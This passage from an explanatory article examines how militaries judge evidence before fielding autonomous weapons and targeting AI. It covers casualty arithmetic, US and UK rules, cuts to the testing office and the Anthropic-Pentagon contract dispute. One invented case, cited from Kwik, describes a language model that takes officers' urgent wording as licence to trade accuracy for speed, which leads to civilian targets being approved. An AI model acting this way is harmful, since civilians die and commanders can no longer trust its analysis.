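| The munition stays inside its square and outside the exclusion circles | A proof, and flights in which a scripted controller tries to leave | Jamming may cause a larger position error than the proof assumes |
| At most 1 mission in 1,000 ends in a wrongful attack | 2,995 test missions without one | The tests may not match the mix of situations in the war |
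| A wrongful attack hurts five civilians on average | Warhead trials and surveys of how many people ride in local vehicles | One crowded bus could hold 40 |
| A correct attack hurts 0.04 civilians on average | Population figures and the size of the warhead's danger area | People may have moved since the count |
| After 20 launches, the launchers wait until analysts have examined the strikes | A counter that the classifier cannot affect | A commander in a hurry may override it |
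| Crews launch only over farmland in daylight | Training records and a software check of the clock and map | The map may be old |

The average number of civilian casualties is then at most

1,000 × 0.04 + 1,000 × 0.001 × 5 = 45.

Correct attacks account for 40 of the 45, so even a perfect classifier would barely reduce the total.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the farmland on the day of the launch will resemble the farmland in the planners' figures. In the earlier example of a war that begins at harvest time, the rate of wrongful attacks rose to about 1 in 330. That would mean about three wrongful attacks, which would cause 15 casualties and bring the total to 55. If displaced families have doubled the number of people in the fields, correct attacks alone would hurt 80. The top claim fails in both cases, although the software hasn't changed. Another thousand flights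 on a test range would do little to support the assumption, but a fresh count of the people in the square might help a lot.

The top claim also leaves out deaths from power cuts and from the enemy's response, but a reader can spot that omission more easily in the case than in a folder of test reports.

### How the United States decides

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this by deciding where, when and how to use a weapon, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

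The directive requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input. It must also be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the department must test it again.

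These are sensible requirements, but "minimize" sets no limit. A programme's managers could say they had done what they could whether they had shown a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 or only below 1 in 100. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

Autonomous weapons that fall under the directive need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need, though the department must now tell Congress about any waiver. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision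 added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process but imposed no major new limits.

The directive does not cover mines, unarmed platforms, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, do not need the senior review. Whether a weapon needs the review can therefore depend on how specific a group must be. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the department's examples include a "particular formation of enemy tanks", which suggests that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad. On that reading, the loitering munition would need the review. Tan also describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm at a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks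 have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

The directive is also unclear about agents that plan and propose attacks. A system such as Agent Network does not fire weapons itself, so it could influence thousands of strikes without the approvals that a single new drone would need.

These rules may already be out of date. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Tan mentions a 90-day window for the update, which would have closed in early September if it began with the memorandum.

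Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft bill that would write the existing review into law and add criteria for testing. The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, giving assessors evidence for some sub-claims that they would otherwise have to guess at. Liang was unsure the bill would pass the full Congress, and the House version defers more to the Pentagon.

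Other American policy favours speed. GAO reports that the department's January 2026 AI strategy called for an "AI first" force and set new timelines for development. The strategy also directed the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect the mission. Those measures would include civilian harm only if someone chose to count it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to name a commander by January 7, 2027 and reach an initial operating capability by October 1. Creating the command requires legislation, although the officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act in time. The approved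 mission is, among other things, to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and it doesn't mention testing. The command's weapons would still fall under the directive, but the people who review them will be dealing with a powerful command that has a deadline to meet.

### The British rules

Britain's policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to AI in general, so it covers targeting software as well as weapons. Its named risk owners keep judging the evidence throughout a system's life, whereas the American directive concentrates on two decisions by very senior officials.

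The American reviewers are further from the programme and may find it easier to refuse approval, but they review the weapon only twice unless something triggers another review. A British risk owner can keep monitoring the system, but may be under pressure from the people who want to use it.

The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, which are non-binding guidance, suit the British approach because they include one for systems that change. Assessors using it argue separately that the agreed changes are adequate and that people will implement and deploy them correctly. For example, a new classifier could be good but installed on only half of the launchers.

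### Who checks the evidence

An assurance case is more convincing if someone outside the programme has tried to find fault with it. In the United States, much of that work is done by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office in the Pentagon that judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. By September, the number of posts had risen to 45.

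GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. Its full oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, but programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost four. Staff told GAO that they had to assess weapons outside their expertise, and that the military services could use fast-track routes to avoid tests that the law requires.

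GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it had not confirmed any case of this. Some programmes had also left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests, and the fast-track figure covers all kinds of weapons, with or without AI. The figures are therefore evidence of weaker checking, but they don't show that the weapons are worse.

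GAO made no formal recommendations in that report. In his memo, Hegseth had justified the cuts by projecting that they would save $300 million a year and improve the forces' "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". In another report on weapon testing, GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

In its October 2026 report on AI, GAO found that the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February, though officials thought the real number was probably higher. The division that is meant to ensure the department uses AI responsibly had filled three of its ten authorised posts (also reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while it was being restructured. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's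 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four of the ten had not identified operational risks. The Air Force said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms, as Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports. GAO warns that ten cases can't represent the whole department. Still, a team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system can't support a claim that someone will notice when the system changes.

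The report advised the defense secretary to write a charter for the department's responsible-AI council, which had not met from late 2024 until August 2025, and to deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations by email.

### Requiring a demonstrated bound

Even a well-staffed review needs a standard for approving a system. The strictest is to field a system only if the evidence supports a stated limit on its harm. The authority should choose that limit before seeing the results, because afterwards it can always pick one that the system has met.

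This standard is feasible for the munition's rate of wrongful attacks, since three weeks of test flights would support a limit of 1 in 1,000, at least under the test conditions. Nobody has shown how to establish such a limit for an agent that proposes strikes, so the standard would keep that agent out of service or confine it to tasks such as tracking spare parts.

One objection to requiring a demonstrated bound on how often a system fails is that no army requires this of its soldiers, although soldiers' mistakes spread more slowly than a software fault. Another is that an exact number can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an ethics paper from researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Iowa, argues that rigorous testing before deployment is essential. But it also suggests that testers may have to accept some risk of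 failure instead of quantifying it precisely, and concentrate on making systems fail "gracefully", without causing harm. An example is a munition that doesn't attack if its camera fails. Designers would still have to demonstrate that the munition behaves this way, which would bound the consequences of a failure instead of its frequency.

### Comparing the system with people

A more lenient standard is to field the system if it does less harm than the human alternative. According to the ethics paper, testers should compare an AI weapon with the available alternatives, including giving some of its tasks to people. This seems fair, because refusing a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than what would be used instead would lead to more civilian deaths.

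The comparison requires good data on people as well as machines. Suppose operators who steer their own drones make a wrongful attack on 1 mission in 500, and the munition does so on 1 in 1,000. Testers would need about 23,500 missions with each to distinguish these rates by the usual statistical standards. Showing operators and the classifier the same recorded approaches would be cheaper. Mistakes that both make don't affect the comparison, so analysts could concentrate on the cases where their answers differ. But operators watching recordings know that nobody will die, and they may be more relaxed, or more careless, than in combat.

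The comparison also depends on the alternative chosen. A tired operator with an old map is easier to outperform than a rested one with this morning's images, and sometimes the realistic alternative is not to attack at all. Even if the munition does less harm on average, it could do more in its worst campaign, because a shared fault can misdirect all 1,000 copies. An authority that uses this standard therefore needs a separate limit on the worst case.

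### Fielding in stages

Both standards rely mainly on evidence gathered before deployment. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2025) argues that some failures will appear only in use, however diligent the testers are. He proposes repeating the assessment as experience with a system accumulates, both in formal review and during operations.

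In one of Kwik's invented cases, drones kill several civilians over a month because local clothing patterns, seen from a particular angle, confuse the recognition software. Testers had checked typical regional clothing but not that angle. In another, officers under pressure write urgent-sounding requests to a language model that helps them analyse targets. The model treats the urgency as an instruction to put speed ahead of accuracy, and many of the targets it helps them approve turn out to be civilian. Kwik accepts that the first deaths in such cases may be genuine accidents. He objects to the later ones, which people could have prevented by reporting the first and acting on what they learned.

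Pooling reports from several units can reveal a fault sooner. Suppose ten platoons each fly ten drone missions a day, and a new fault causes a wrongful attack on 1 mission in 100. Each platoon sees one such attack about every ten days and may treat it as bad luck. Together, the platoons see about one a day. A headquarters that pools their reports could notice the pattern within a few days, but if it reviews them only once a month, about 30 wrongful attacks will happen first.

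Gradual deployment limits the harm in the meantime. The ethics paper cites a proposal for "graded autonomy", in which a system takes on riskier unsupervised tasks step by step, as a trainee doctor does. For the munition, an authority could make each stage small enough that it would expect no more than one wrongful attack even if the failure rate were at its current upper limit. After 299 test missions without a failure, that limit is 1%, which allows 100 launches. If none of those fail, the total of 399 missions without a failure allows another 133. Each stage is a third larger than the last, so the sixth would complete a campaign of 1,000 launches. The authority would have started with a tenth of the tests that a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires.

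Staging makes the people in the search area part of the test, which is a serious drawback. They run a higher risk in the early stages than they would after full testing, and nobody asks for their consent. The authority could begin in places without civilians, but success there is weak evidence of success in a landscape full of tractors. Staging also depends on someone recognising each failure. If investigators can't reach the wrecks, a bad stage may look like a good one, and the authority will then launch more.

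Kwik doesn't present his framework as a binding legal duty. He assumes that the military has already met its obligations to test and review the system, so an authority that used the framework as a reason to test less would be misusing it. He adds that militaries already know many of the practices in the framework but find it hard to apply them consistently.

### The cost of delay

Hegseth defends a different standard. In November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is that troops die while a useful weapon waits for approval, so a military should accept more doubt about the weapon to deliver it sooner.

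The argument is sound in principle. Suppose the munition would save ten soldiers a week. Three weeks of test flights then cost 30 lives. Suppose also that, without the tests, a hidden fault could cause 200 wrongful attacks and kill 400 people. If q is the chance that the munition has this fault and the tests would find it, testing saves lives overall only when

400q > 30, or q > 7.5%.

A military could estimate q from how often past tests exposed serious faults, which is a reason to keep good test records. A contractor currently manages the test data, and one question GAO raised for Congress was whether the independent test office needs its own repository.

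The calculation applies only to a war already under way. In peacetime nobody dies because the munition is delayed, though a war might start before it is ready. The ten lives a week are also a prediction about the weapon's performance, which nobody can trust without tests. If the munition mistakes haystacks for targets, it won't save those soldiers. The weapon would also benefit and harm different people. The soldiers belong to the army that makes the decision, while most of the 400 may be civilians on the other side, whom the law requires that army to protect.

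Rivals can use the same argument. The ethics paper warns of a security dilemma, in which one state's investment in AI weapons makes others feel less safe and hurry to deploy their own without enough testing. Each state might be right that delaying would harm it, yet all of them could end up with less reliable weapons and no lasting advantage.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a supplier and a military disagreed publicly about whether the evidence was good enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's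 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February 26.

Amodei's stated reason was that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, although he allowed that such weapons might one day matter for national defence. His reasoning is close to the demonstrated-bound standard. The department answered that the law should limit how it uses a product, and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

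The department would need evidence that a model is reliable enough even if the contract allowed "any lawful use", because the law already requires commanders to anticipate the effects of an attack. "Any lawful use" is also far too broad to serve as an operating envelope, though the department could still declare a narrower one for each system.

However, a supplier's ban could be too broad, ruling out a gun that shoots down missiles over empty sea along with a munition that searches for targets over a town. A good assurance case needs the supplier's knowledge of how its model was trained and where it tends to fail, as well as the military's knowledge of the mission and the surroundings. A dispute like this one makes it harder for the two sides to share what they know.

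A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the exclusion. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. The case concerned the department's power to exclude a supplier, so the ruling doesn't establish whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar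 rulings in three major cases since 2018.
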